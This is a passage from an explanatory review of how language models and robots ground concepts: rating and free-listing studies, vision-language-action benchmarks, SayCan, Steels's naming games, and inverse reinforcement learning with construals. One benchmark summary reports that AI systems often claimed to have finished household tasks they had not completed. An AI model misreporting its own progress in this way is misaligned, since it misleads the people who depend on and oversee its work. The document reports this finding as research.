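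The published version adds two Google models, PaLM and Gemini. Like the preprint, it also tests whether one run of a model matches an individual person less well than a second person does. There was no evidence that the model did worse in 16 of 28 comparisons on the seven scales that name no sense or movement, 4 of 24 sensory comparisons and 2 of 20 motor ones. GPT-4 accounted for all six of the sensory and motor cases. According to the preprint, GPT-4 did this well on touch, sight, taste and interoception. This is an easier test than matching the average of many people, because two individuals often disagree about such ratings.

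Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons why models matched people least well on movement. People may rarely describe movement in writing, as when a recipe includes kneading the dough but not how the shoulders move. Or knowledge of movement may depend more on having moved.

### The grounding gap

These models are now several generations old. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including some of the strongest available that spring, on free listing and ratings.

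For the main listing experiment, the researchers took 293 abstract nouns from an earlier German study and had each model list four properties per noun, in ten separate runs. Another language model sorted the answers into the four categories of the "sympathy" example. When the researchers re-sorted three models' answers by hand, the average correlation barely changed.

No model's answers correlated with people's above about 0.37, whereas the researchers estimate that two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. The models listed too many loosely associated words and too few emotions and inner states. They mentioned sights, sounds and movements about as often as people did, but often for different nouns. Larger models did no better than small ones. In a second experiment, with 236 abstract words and different categories, the best model reached 0.36, compared with 0.91 for people. In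 both experiments, the leading models resembled one another more than they resembled people.

The same models did far better at rating 751 nouns on 14 scales, including colour, emotion, morality and self-motion:

| Model | Free listing | Ratings, all 14 scales | Ratings, self-motion only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.375 | 0.707 | 0.495 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.373 | 0.703 | 0.375 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.301 | 0.717 | 0.432 |
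| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.277 | 0.760 | 0.583 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.264 | 0.755 | 0.393 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.256 | 0.719 | 0.119 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.196 | 0.706 | 0.614 |

The main text of the paper compares the best rating result, 0.76, with a human ceiling of about 0.89, but the appendices give a ceiling of 0.78, which the best model nearly reaches. Larger models did better, especially on the sensory scales, where Google's Gemma rose from slightly below zero in its smallest version to 0.70 in its largest. Scores for self-motion stayed weak and erratic at every size, which fits Xu and colleagues' result, although this is a single scale.

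The gap in free listing is probably real, but comparing 0.37 with 0.97 exaggerates it. The 0.97 ceiling measures how well one group of people matches another. Ten runs of one model may be more like one person answering ten times, and one person's lists would match a group's less closely than a second group's would. The translation from German may also have lowered the models' score, though the second experiment used English instructions and had similar results.

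Chlapanis and colleagues' figures suggest that the gap is wider for abstract concepts but exists for concrete ones too, although they describe it as specific to abstract concepts. On 119 concrete words, the models' correlations ranged from 0.29 to 0.53, far below the human figure of more than 0.9.

### Knowing when asked

A rating question such as "rate how far you relate this word with human emotion" directs the model to emotion. In free listing, the model has to bring up emotion unaided, which its training does little to encourage. A language model learns to predict the next word from the words before it, which would favour "court" and "law" as answers to "justice" over the anger of somebody who has been cheated. Chlapanis and colleagues think this training explains the surplus of word associations, and they doubt that more of it will close the gap.

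They also looked for the missing information inside two of the smaller Gemma models, using sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into many separate patterns. For most scales, they found a pattern whose strength correlated with people's ratings at 0.6 to 0.8, even though the prompts asked only for free listing. When they strengthened a pattern linked to emotion, the model listed more inner states. So these models had some of the relevant information while producing their lists, but it influenced the lists too little. Some of the patterns also responded to unrelated words.

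A differently worded prompt might therefore bring out more than an ordinary question does. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) tests whether sensory cues in the prompt help text-only models reason about captions as if they were pictures. It points out that finding weak sensory representations does not rule out better ones.

Suppose a care home resident asks a robot to clear her bedside table, without telling it to consider what would upset her. If asked, the robot's planner would correctly predict that she would be frightened to wake up without her glasses within reach. That prediction protects her only if something prompts the planner to make it before the robot puts the glasses in a drawer. The patients who cannot feel pain had a similar difficulty. They judged pain well from descriptions but less well when they had to notice it for themselves.

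Engineers could make the planner answer a list of questions about pain, fear, embarrassment and so on before it acts. The task would then be closer to rating properties, which models do well, than to listing them unprompted. But the questions would slow the robot down and cover only what the engineers had thought of. Nobody has shown that the properties a model lists predict what its plans leave out, so the risk for robots is extrapolated from a task about nouns.

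### Training on pictures, movements and ratings

If models' concepts differ from people's because models learn from text, training on pictures should help. Xu and colleagues found some evidence for this. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the scales most closely tied to vision, and the strength of that tie accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in improvement. For Gemini's improvement over PaLM, the figure was 26 per cent. But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides its use of pictures, and OpenAI has not published the details.

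A fairer test compares a vision-language model with the text model it was built from. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for several pairs among the 30 models it tests. The models answered 1,400 multiple-choice questions written only in words, such as whether your elbows are higher or lower than your hips when you stand with your hands behind your back. Across four pairs, training on images raised accuracy by an average of 2.3 percentage points.

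The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 69 per cent right, compared with 86 per cent for a group of seven graduate students. Surprisingly, it scored slightly higher than the students on sound, touch, taste and smell, with 92 per cent to their 88. Text evidently contains enough information about these senses, such as which foods are bitter. The model scored only 60 per cent on visual questions, compared with the students' 85, and many of the hardest involved mentally rotating, folding or cutting a shape. All the models tested struggled more with spatial reasoning, but they are old now, and newer models may do better. The questions did not cover hunger, pain or other sensations from inside the body.

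Other comparisons also show little benefit from pictures. In Chlapanis and colleagues' results, the 4- and 8-billion-parameter vision-language versions of Qwen3 scored below the text versions of the same size on both listing and rating. *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?* (2026) compares matched pairs of vision-language and text models with brain scans of people reading. The two kinds of model were practically equal at matching activity across the whole cortex, though the vision-language models better predicted when readers' eyes would jump back to earlier words.

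Learning through movement might add something that pictures do not. Milano and Nolfi (2026), in *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, trained a simulated agent to follow instructions such as "pick up the blue key" on a small grid. The agent learned the words only by imitating a demonstrator's movements. For each of the 108 possible instructions, the researchers found the 15 closest others in the agent's representation and in a language model's. About 70 per cent of these neighbours were the same, compared with 13 per cent for random representations.

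The agreement is less striking in finer detail. The instructions combine six verb phrases, three objects and six colours, so each one shares its verb phrase with 17 others. Two systems that grouped instructions by verb phrase and agreed on nothing else would share 88 per cent of their 15 nearest neighbours (15 in 17), but they would have the same single nearest neighbour only 6 per cent of the time (1 in 17). The agent and the language models had the same single nearest neighbour about 5 per cent of the time, so much of the match could come from this coarse sorting. Milano and Nolfi caution that similar geometry is not the same as understanding or equivalent function.

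The largest gains came from training directly on people's ratings. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) further trained GPT-4o-mini, a small model, on sensory and motor ratings of English words. The correlation between its distances and people's, computed as in the pasta example, rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings instead raised the English result to 0.58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but the match on movement also improved, from 0.11 to 0.35.

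These gains depended on the format of the task. When Wu and colleagues trained the model on sensory knowledge in question-and-answer form, its ratings did not improve on 5 of the 11 scales. If knowledge transfers so poorly between two kinds of written question, there is little reason to expect ratings to transfer to how a robot handles a hot pan.

### Do capable models converge on one picture of the world?

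Some researchers expect these differences to shrink as models improve. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues propose that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They argue that few representations can serve many tasks, so systems that become good at many tasks have fewer ways to differ. They compared how similar captions are in a language model's representations with how similar the corresponding pictures are in a vision model's, and found that the two matched more closely for better language models. The match was still only about 0.16 on a scale up to 1, and they left open whether that score is high.

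John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, had earlier proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis: that most of the physical world can be summarized with little of its detail, that human concepts are largely such summaries, and that a wide range of minds would learn roughly the same ones. For example, a bath contains more than a billion billion billion molecules, but almost all the detail of their individual motion averages out before it affects anything else, and what remains is mostly the temperature. If the hypothesis is right, a machine would already have something close to many human concepts, and engineers would only have to find them.

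The evidence that models resemble one another is fairly good. *Seeing What Tastes Good* (2025) examines how well vision models and language models capture attributes of everyday objects, and finds that all the strong models correlate highly. But language models learn from much the same text, so their agreement is weak evidence that they have learned how the world is structured rather than how people write about it. Chlapanis and colleagues' listing results show that models can agree with one another and still differ from people. Those results do not refute either hypothesis, because both concern internal representations rather than lists of words, and the patterns inside Gemma offer some support.

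A more basic limit is what each system can observe. Huh and colleagues' mathematical argument strictly holds only if every kind of observation preserves all the information about the underlying events. The thermometer in the bath loses some of that information, since it gives the same reading whoever is getting in. Any competent system that deals with water is likely to form the concept of temperature. "Toasty" also depends on the bather's skin and nerves, and a system has a reason to form that concept only if it has information about bathers and some use for it. Text supplies some of that information, which may be why models rate emotional words so well.

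Even if a robot's concepts closely matched people's, it might not act on them appropriately. Muttenthaler and colleagues review cases in which models that match people more closely don't perform better. Models that are better at recognising objects often match human judgements of similarity less well, and in one study models that were very unlike people learned new tasks from a few examples about as efficiently as models that were very like them. A planner could give "scald" the highest possible score for pain and still produce a plan that doesn't include checking the water, while a thermostatic valve on the tap would prevent the burn without having any concepts.

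## How do robots connect words with what they see and do?

Even if a robot's concept of a cup matched a person's, the robot would still have to find a cup in its camera image and close its hand around it. Researchers have tried several ways of connecting words with objects and movements. In the 1990s, some had machines work out a vocabulary among themselves by pointing. Around 2022, others combined a language model with a list of movements that a robot had already learned. Many developers now train a single model that turns pictures and an instruction directly into movement.

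### Agreeing on words by pointing

Luc Steels, a Belgian AI researcher, wanted to know whether machines could develop a shared vocabulary that nobody had programmed into them. His Talking Heads experiment ran from 1999 to 2001, according to Language Science Press, which publishes his book on it. At each site, two cameras on motorised mounts faced a white board with coloured shapes. Software agents took turns operating the cameras and travelled over the internet between Antwerp, Tokyo and other cities. A new agent started without any words or categories.

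The agents played a guessing game. The speaker picked a shape, looked for a category that fit this shape and no other in view, and said its word for that category. The hearer looked up the word's category, found the shape that fit it, and pointed by turning its camera. If the hearer was wrong, the speaker pointed to the right shape. Each agent kept a score for every word-category pairing, adjusted the scores after each game, and preferred high-scoring pairings in later games. *A Practical Guide to Studying Emergent Communication through Grounded Language Games* (2020) explains that in such games, each agent perceives the scene through its own sensors and has no access to the other's internal state.

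Suppose the cameras describe each shape by three numbers from 0 to 1:

| Shape | Distance from left edge | Height on board | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Rectangle | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.33 |

Agents make categories by cutting a scale in half, and they cut the halves again when they need finer distinctions. In one game, the speaker picks the triangle from two shapes on a board. Both shapes are equally bright, but only the triangle has a height below 0.5, so the speaker describes it as "low". It has two words for "low", *lu* with a score of 0.6 and *bomida* with 0.3, and it says *lu* because that word has the higher score. The hearer has paired *lu* with "left", with a score of 0.5. Only the triangle is in the left half of the board, so the hearer points to it and the game succeeds.

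In this example, a success adds 0.1 to the score of the pairing used and takes 0.1 from its rivals. The speaker's score for *lu* as "low" rises to 0.7 and its score for *bomida* falls to 0.2. The hearer's score for *lu* as "left" rises to 0.6. Both agents are now more confident in the word, although they mean different things by it.

Somebody then adds a circle at the top left of the board. The speaker says "lu" for the triangle again, but the hearer finds two shapes on the left and can't choose. After the speaker points to the triangle, the hearer lowers its score for "left" to 0.5 and stores "low" as a second meaning of "lu". If such scenes keep occurring, the score for "low" will overtake the score for "left". But if every low shape were on the left, the agents would keep succeeding and never discover that they meant different things by the word.

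Different viewpoints cause the opposite problem. The two cameras stood about a metre apart, so a shape near the middle of the board might have a horizontal position of 0.48 for one agent and 0.53 for the other. Both agents could mean the same thing by "left" and still disagree about whether that shape was on the left. Even so, in one of Steels's simulations, after 500 games, two agents that started with nothing succeeded in almost every game. Steels and Tony Belpaeme later gave agents colours to name, and *Models of symbol emergence in communication* (2023) reports that the agents had to coordinate their colour categories as well as their words to succeed.

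A robot that pairs "toasty" with 40 °C and a resident who pairs it with a feeling could agree in the same imperfect way. The evening she came in from the winter garden would be like the scene with the circle, because their meanings would call for different baths. The robot could adjust its scores only after the water had hurt her.

Steels's agents could also settle on any sounds, whereas a robot has to learn words that people already use. *Lexical Consensus* (2026) studies a case closer to the robot's, in which the researchers supply made-up words and the agents have to tie them to examples and agree on them. It examines how far success depends on whether the examples of a word look alike. Cups mostly look alike but keepsakes don't, so a robot that learned only by looking would have trouble with the word "keepsake" however many examples it saw.

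### Multiplying what helps by what works

An affordance is an action that an object or situation makes possible for an agent with a given body. Lifting a mug is an affordance for a robot with a gripper, but not for one with only a camera. A language model's training text contains little information about what a particular robot can do from where it is standing, so the model's plans may include steps the robot can't carry out.

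Google researchers addressed this with SayCan, which they described in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022). The robot has a fixed list of trained skills, each with a short description in words. For every skill, the language model estimates how likely it is to be a useful next step, given the request and the steps already taken. A second component, called a value function, estimates how likely the skill is to succeed in the robot's current situation. SayCan multiplies the two numbers and carries out the skill with the highest product:

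score = P(skill helps | request, steps so far) × P(skill succeeds | current situation)

Suppose a resident says that she has spilled her tea, and the robot is in the corridor with empty hands. The numbers are invented:

| Skill | Would it help? | Would it work? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Vacuum the floor | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

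If the robot relied only on the language model, it would try to pick up the sponge and close its gripper on air. With only the value function, it would look for a sponge whatever the resident had asked for. Using both, it looks for a sponge because doing so is useful for the request and feasible from where it is. Once the robot is in front of a sponge, both estimates change. Finding one is no longer useful, while picking it up might now score 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56.

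The researchers found that improving the language model alone improved the robot's performance. They also warned that SayCan inherits the language model's biases and limitations. With this method, the robot can choose only among skills on its list. SayCan doesn't change the language model's concept of a sponge. The word connects to a real sponge only because engineers attached it to a skill that picks one up.

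### One model from camera to motor

PaLM-E, a Google model from 2023, put pictures and words into a single sequence. Software cut the camera image into small squares and turned each square into a list of numbers, in the same format as the lists that represented words, so the model could process "bring me the" and a picture of a cup together. Its output was still text, such as a list of steps, and separate control software moved the robot.

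RT-2, which Google published the same year, produced the movements too. It divided the range of each part of a movement, such as how far the hand goes sideways, into 256 steps and treated each step's number as a word. If the hand can move up to 5 cm either way, each step covers about 0.4 mm. A move of 2 cm to the right is 70 per cent of the way along the scale, at step 179. The model learned to predict "179" from an image and an instruction, much as a language model predicts the next word.

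Developers have since changed how these models produce movement. The π0 models from the American company Physical Intelligence start from random numbers and refine them into a short stretch of smooth motion. Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5 (2025) alternates between reasoning and acting during a task. World-action models, a newer rival to VLAs, predict both the robot's movements and what its cameras will see next. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 160 robot benchmarks and finds that only 11 explicitly compare VLAs with models that predict in this way. It concludes that existing benchmarks cannot show whether prediction helps a robot act.

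Several vision-language-action models (VLAs) succeed more than 95 per cent of the time on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 has cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data.

A much harder test produced far lower scores. Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *Benchmarking Physical Agency*, gave 13 systems up to 60 simulated household tasks, such as finding a hidden object or fitting a cutting board into a narrow slot. The best system, Claude Fable 5.2, completed 13 of the 60. π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T-N1.5, both VLAs, each completed three of 59. No system made any progress on 27 of the 59 tasks that all of them attempted. Claude Fable, a general vision-language model, had help that the VLAs lacked, because it only chose the targets and motions while a controller carried them out. Each system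 also had only one attempt per task. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the tasks with GPT-6.1-Sol, its score changed on 11 of the 60, though its average hardly changed.

The vision-language models often picked out the right object but failed at another part of the task. In three tasks, the robot had to use a mirror to identify an object and then move it. The object reached its destination in all 24 attempts, but only one attempt left it standing stably where the instruction required. In 279 attempts, the models reported that they had finished. They had met the goal in 41 of these and made no progress in 196.

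After each attempt, the vision-language models answered questions about the scene and what had happened in it. They answered every question correctly after 347 of 480 attempts, but 72 per cent of those attempts had made no progress towards the goal. By Zhou and colleagues' totals, the figure was about 88 per cent for attempts with a wrong answer. Correct answers therefore went with better performance, but describing a scene correctly was not enough to change it as asked.

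### Does the instruction make a difference?

A robot that puts the bowl on the plate when told to may be following the instruction, or it may have learned to do this whenever it sees that table. Results on the LIBERO benchmark often don't show which. Hou and Zhao (2026) point out in *LangGap* that LIBERO typically assigns one task to each arrangement of objects, so a robot can infer the task from the image alone.

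In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten vision-language-action models by changing one thing at a time. When they left the instruction blank, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on LIBERO's Object tasks, and its score fell significantly only on the long tasks. When they asked for tomato sauce in a scene where the model had learned to pick up alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robot still tended to reach for the soup.

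Rewording the instruction while keeping the task the same lowered success by between 14 and 50 percentage points, depending on the model, with an average of 25. Fei and colleagues call this a minor effect because moving the camera lowered success far more, and they conclude that the models tend to ignore instructions completely. That conclusion is too strong, because rewording would not have lowered the success of a model that ignored the words completely.

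Translating the instructions gives a clearer idea of how robots use the words. *When Does Language Matter?* (2026) tested two VLAs on LIBERO instructions in nine languages besides English. One model's success on the Object tasks barely changed in French or Spanish. On the Goal tasks, it fell from 98 per cent in English to between 6 and 15 per cent in the other languages. The ten Goal tasks share one scene, so a robot can't tell from the picture which one to do. A robot that always did the same task would be right 10 per cent of the time, and the model averaged 11 per cent over the nine languages.

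So the model had been using the English sentences, at least to tell ten familiar ones apart. With translated instructions, it did little better than guess. Foreign text affected it even when the picture was sufficient, since Arabic instructions lowered its score on the Object tasks by 25 points. The unfamiliar words apparently disrupted its movements without giving it any useful information.

Hou and Zhao kept the scenes from LIBERO and wrote 59 new tasks for them, then ran π0.5 on both sets:

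| Change to the instruction | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original tasks) | 800 | 750 | 93.8% |
| A different object | 760 | 223 | 29.3% |
| A different one of several similar objects | 100 | 11 | 11.0% |
| A drawer action instead | 60 | 19 | 31.7% |
| A different destination | 260 | 0 | 0% |

When the destination changed from the plate to the stove, for example, the robot never put the bowl on the stove. When the instruction named a different object, success rates ranged from 0 to 80 per cent across tasks, and Hou and Zhao think the model succeeded where the new instruction resembled its training. A low success rate alone does not prove that a model failed to connect the words with the right place, since it may have identified the stove but been unable to move the bowl there. But Fei and colleagues saw robots carry out the old task after the instruction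 had changed, which poor motor skill alone would not explain.

Training on the new tasks helped only partly. With 56 demonstrations of one task, success on it rose from about 4 to 90 per cent, which Hou and Zhao attribute to memorisation. With five new tasks and one original, success on the new ones rose from 0 to 28 per cent, but only to 4 per cent when the training also included all 40 original tasks. Hou and Zhao conclude that the limitation is fundamental, but their evidence is too weak to show this, because they adjusted only a small part of the model on a single graphics card and tested each task five or ten times. The training data is a more likely cause. Hou and Zhao cite an audit of VLA datasets which found that fewer than 2 per cent of the instructions were linguistically unique. Training on the same few sentences thousands of times does little to teach a model what their parts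 mean.

Newer models handle rewording better, according to their developers. *StellaVLA* (2026) reports an average of 85.1 per cent across all the LIBERO-Plus disturbances, and *ProGAL-VLA* (2026) reports 85.5 per cent, with 93.6 per cent on reworded instructions. These scores are hard to interpret because, if the scene alone shows what the task is, a model that ignores the words would pass any test of rewording. To detect this, researchers must keep the scene the same and change what the instruction means. *ProGAL-VLA* partly addresses the problem with a separate measure of "language ignorance". By that measure, the request influenced its robot most when the robot acted on a goal that the system had first checked against the objects in view.

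Tests of how well models handle reworded instructions give conflicting results. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) ran models on paraphrased LIBERO instructions and found success rates from 51 to 82 per cent. The model with the best LIBERO-Plus average came fourth on the paraphrases. Most of this evidence comes from simulation and from models that outsiders can download and run, so we can infer little from it about Gemini Robotics. Zhou and colleagues did not test the Gemini Robotics models either.

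### Does a body teach a model about language?

Amin and Rayz (2024) argue in *Embodied Language Learning* that if meaning depends on acting in the world, a model trained in a robot should understand language better than the same model trained on text. For example, a robot can't see whether an opaque carton is empty, but it can lift the carton and tell from its force sensors. A learner that connects "empty" and "heavy" with effort might then reason better about pouring, stacking and carrying, and perhaps even about metaphors that draw on physical experience, such as "a heavy responsibility".

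The results were discouraging. PaLM-E lost some of its general language ability after training on robot tasks, and its smaller versions lost the most. Some other systems kept the language model fixed while training the rest, so the language model could not have learned anything from the robot. Gato, a model that could both chat and control a robot arm, produced poor text. The benefit in the other direction was also limited, since training RT-2 on pictures and text from the web did not give its robot any new motions.

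A body could still help a robot learn language. PaLM-E's losses may be due more to the narrow data used in robot training than to having a body. A few thousand variations on "put the bowl on the plate" teach little about language. The simulated agent described earlier, which learned its words only by imitating movements, grouped instructions roughly as language models do, but its world contained just three kinds of object. Amin and Rayz propose a more direct test, which would compare a model's performance on figurative language, physical reasoning and general language tasks before and after robot training. To be convincing, the test would also need robot data with much more varied language. Until someone runs it, the claim that robots will understand words better because they have bodies remains a reasonable guess.

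### Two identical cups

All these methods can connect "cup" to something real. An agent like Steels's could use the word to distinguish a cup from the plate beside it by shape. SayCan connects the word to a skill with a known chance of success, and a VLA connects it to the finger movements that usually follow an image of a cup. These connections are enough for a robot to bring a resident her tea, though philosophers may doubt whether they amount to meaning.

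Suppose a robot's owner keeps a cup that belonged to her late husband on a shelf beside an identical one. SayCan's value function wouldn't protect the husband's cup, because it would give both the same chance of a successful grasp, say 0.9. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* suggests that other sources of grounding could enter the calculation in the same way, so an engineer might add a third factor for how likely the owner is to approve. If that factor were 0.95 for the ordinary cup and 0.10 for the husband's, the robot would reach for the ordinary one. But the robot can't get those approval estimates from its camera or gripper. Its force sensors would record the same sudden loss of weight whichever cup it dropped.

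## How can a robot infer values from a person who sees the world differently?

A robot might learn which of two identical cups to leave alone by watching its owner. Suppose that on five mornings in a row she takes the ordinary cup and leaves her late husband's on the shelf. Either she wants to keep his cup out of use, or she doesn't mind which one she drinks from. Before watching, the robot gives the first explanation a probability of 0.2 and the second 0.8. If she is protecting his cup, she takes the ordinary one 95 per cent of the time, and if she doesn't mind, she takes it half the time. The probability of seeing those five mornings is therefore 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.77, if she is protecting the cup, and 0.5<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.03, if she doesn't mind. Multiplying these by the starting probabilities gives 0.155 and 0.025, so the robot should now be about 86 per cent sure that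 she is protecting the cup.

This is inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring the reward function a person seems to be pursuing from what the person does. If *R* is a candidate reward function, the calculation is

P(*R* | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | *R*) × P(*R*)

P(*R*) is the probability the robot gave to *R* beforehand. P(behaviour | *R*) depends on a theory of how people act on what they want. The usual theory is that people choose better actions more often but don't always choose the best one. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(*β* × the action's value), where *β* measures how reliably the person chooses well. At *β* = 0 she chooses at random. If *β* is 1 and one of two actions is worth 2.2 points more than the other, she chooses the better one about 90 per cent of the time, because e<sup>2.2</sup> is about 9.

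A reward function is more useful to a robot than a record of movements, because it applies in new situations. A robot that has inferred the owner's wish can also keep the cup out of the dishwasher. But the inference depends on what the robot assumes about her. If her husband's cup is at the back of the shelf and arthritis stops her from reaching that far, the robot cannot tell from the five mornings what she treasures.

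### A robot that knows it does not know

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe two problems with having a robot watch people and adopt their apparent reward function. The first is that the robot may pursue the reward for itself. If it sees someone make coffee every morning, it should learn to bring her coffee, not to get coffee for itself. Designers can fix this by making the human's reward the robot's permanent objective. The second is that people who do things efficiently are poor teachers. Someone who makes coffee quickly doesn't show the robot where the spare coffee is, or what to do when the pot has been left on the hot plate.

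Their alternative is a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward. The human knows the value of *θ*, a parameter that describes what she wants. The robot has only a probability for each possible value and updates these probabilities as it watches her. Both players do better if the robot learns *θ*, so the human has a reason to teach it.

In one of their examples, a person makes two office supplies and then a robot makes many more. A paperclip is worth *θ* to her and a staple is worth 1 − *θ*. The robot can make either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose *θ* is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that she prefers staples and makes 90, worth 45.90. If she makes one of each, they are worth 1.00, but the robot concludes that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50.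 She loses 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.10 on the robot's.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulated navigation task. The human steered first, and the robot then continued alone using the reward function it had inferred. When the human went straight to the best spot and stayed there, the robot learned little about anywhere else. It did much better when the human chose a route meant to be informative. The robot learned most when it expected the human to be fairly but not perfectly rational.

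In this game, both players see the true state of the world at every step, and the robot is uncertain only about what the human wants. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) relies on the human having full information to reduce the computation exponentially and to drop the assumption that the human is rational. But a care home resident doesn't have full information, and may not know that the bath is already running or that the lift is working again.

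### Alice and the unlocked building

People plan with a construal, a simplified picture of a situation that leaves out much of what is there. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a pedestrian standing in a bike lane he hasn't noticed. An observer who assumes he knows about the lane might conclude that he wants to be hit by a bicycle.

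In the main example, Alice wants coffee and strongly prefers a family bakery to a fast-food shop. The only way into the bakery's courtyard is through a building that she doesn't know is unlocked, so she goes to the fast-food shop. A robot that assumes she knows the building is unlocked will conclude that she prefers the fast-food shop.

Rane and colleagues' remedy is to infer the reward function and the construal together. They write *T* for what each action really leads to and *T̃* for what the person thinks it leads to:

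P(*R*, *T̃* | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | *R*, *T̃*) × P(*R*, *T̃*)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the robot starts with no idea which shop Alice prefers and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance she knows the building is open. If she thinks she can reach both shops, she goes to her favourite 90 per cent of the time. If she thinks she can reach only the fast-food shop, she goes there 90 per cent of the time and otherwise goes home.

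| Alice prefers | Knows the building is open | Starting probability | Chance of fast food | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Bakery | No | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Fast food | Yes | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Fast food | No | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.36 |

A robot that assumes Alice knows about the building uses only the rows marked "Yes" and becomes 90 per cent sure that she prefers fast food (0.09 out of 0.10). A robot that uses all four rows is only 55 per cent sure (0.45 out of 0.82), so it still can't tell what she likes, but it avoids a confident mistake.

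More trips help if the circumstances vary. Suppose Alice makes the same choice at a second courtyard like this one, then goes to the bakery on a street where both shops face the pavement. The first robot has seen two visits to fast food and one to the bakery, so it remains 90 per cent sure that she prefers fast food. The second robot is now 88 per cent sure that she prefers the bakery, and 97 per cent sure that she doesn't know about the unlocked buildings.

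This result depends on the starting probabilities. If the second robot had begun 95 per cent sure that Alice knew about the buildings, the same three trips would have left it only 36 per cent sure that she preferred the bakery. An engineer therefore needs a reasonable estimate of what people in the area know, as well as a list of things they might not know.

Rane and colleagues tested the idea in small grid mazes with a pink goal and a yellow goal. Some of the blue blocks in the way had light blue notches that a walker could pass through, like the unlocked buildings. Simulated walkers preferred either pink or yellow, and either used the notches or treated every block as solid. Each of these four kinds of walker crossed three mazes. The two methods did about equally well for walkers who understood the notches. The hard case was a walker who preferred pink but didn't understand the notches,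 and so reached pink in only one of the three mazes. The joint method correctly inferred that this walker preferred pink, while the standard method was confident that the walker preferred yellow.

They then showed the same walks to 100 people and asked which goal each walker preferred. In the hard case, 70 per cent answered correctly, compared with 98 or 99 per cent in the other three cases. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so most participants took the walker's ignorance into account, but 30 per cent made the same mistake as the standard method.

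The study is weaker evidence that people reason like this without help, because the instructions contained most of the solution. Participants read that each walker would always go to the preferred colour if it seemed accessible, and that a goal might seem inaccessible to someone who wasn't paying attention to notches. Rane and colleagues also report that people's answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint method's and at 0.76 with the standard method's, but each correlation uses only four data points.

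The joint method also had an easy task, because the researchers had built in the assumption that a notch was the only thing a walker might overlook. They acknowledge that a fixed list like this would be inadequate outside a maze. A resident might be wrong about the time, the weather, which medicine she has taken or whether her daughter is visiting, and the robot would have to consider every combination. It would also need to represent whatever she is thinking about, and learning the features it lacks is a separate problem.

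### How large the error can be

Rane and colleagues give an upper limit on the harm from ignoring a person's construal. It applies to the gap in performance between a robot that takes the construal into account and one that doesn't:

gap ≤ *γ*|*R*|<sub>max</sub> / (1 − *γ*)² × largest mismatch between *T* and *T̃*

|*R*|<sub>max</sub> is the largest reward, positive or negative, that a single step can bring. The discount factor *γ* is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At *γ* = 0.9, a reward one step later counts for 90 per cent as much. To find the mismatch for an action, add up the differences between the real probability of each outcome and the probability the person assigns to it. For example, if a door always opens but she thinks it sticks one time in ten, the differences are 0.1 for "opens" and 0.1 for "sticks", and the mismatch is 0.2.

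With *γ* = 0.9 and |*R*|<sub>max</sub> = 1, the factor in front of the mismatch is 0.9/0.01 = 90, so a mismatch of 0.2 permits a gap of up to 18. Total discounted reward must lie between −10 and 10, so no gap can exceed 20. A slightly wrong belief about one door could therefore, in principle, produce nearly the largest possible gap. But 18 is only an upper limit, and in most buildings a sticking door would make hardly any difference.

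The formula is useless for larger misunderstandings. With these settings, any mismatch above about 0.22 gives a limit higher than 20, which is the largest gap that can occur. Alice is certain that the building is locked when it is open, so her mismatch is 2, the largest possible, and the formula gives a limit of 180.

The formula also comes from a different problem, in which the learner's world actually works differently from the expert's, as when a self-driving car learns from demonstrations in another model of car. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020) proved it in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, and they state that the limit is tight, meaning that no smaller limit would hold in every case. Alice walks through the same city as the robot but is wrong about it, and Rane and colleagues don't give the further argument needed to apply the formula to her.

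In Viano and colleagues' own remedy, the learner looks for behaviour that holds up under the worst conditions within a chosen distance of its own, so it doesn't need to work out how the expert's world differs. In their experiments, this learner performed more steadily than the standard method when the two worlds differed. A similar robot in the care home might be more cautious without discovering what a resident has misunderstood.

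### When the person sees less than the robot

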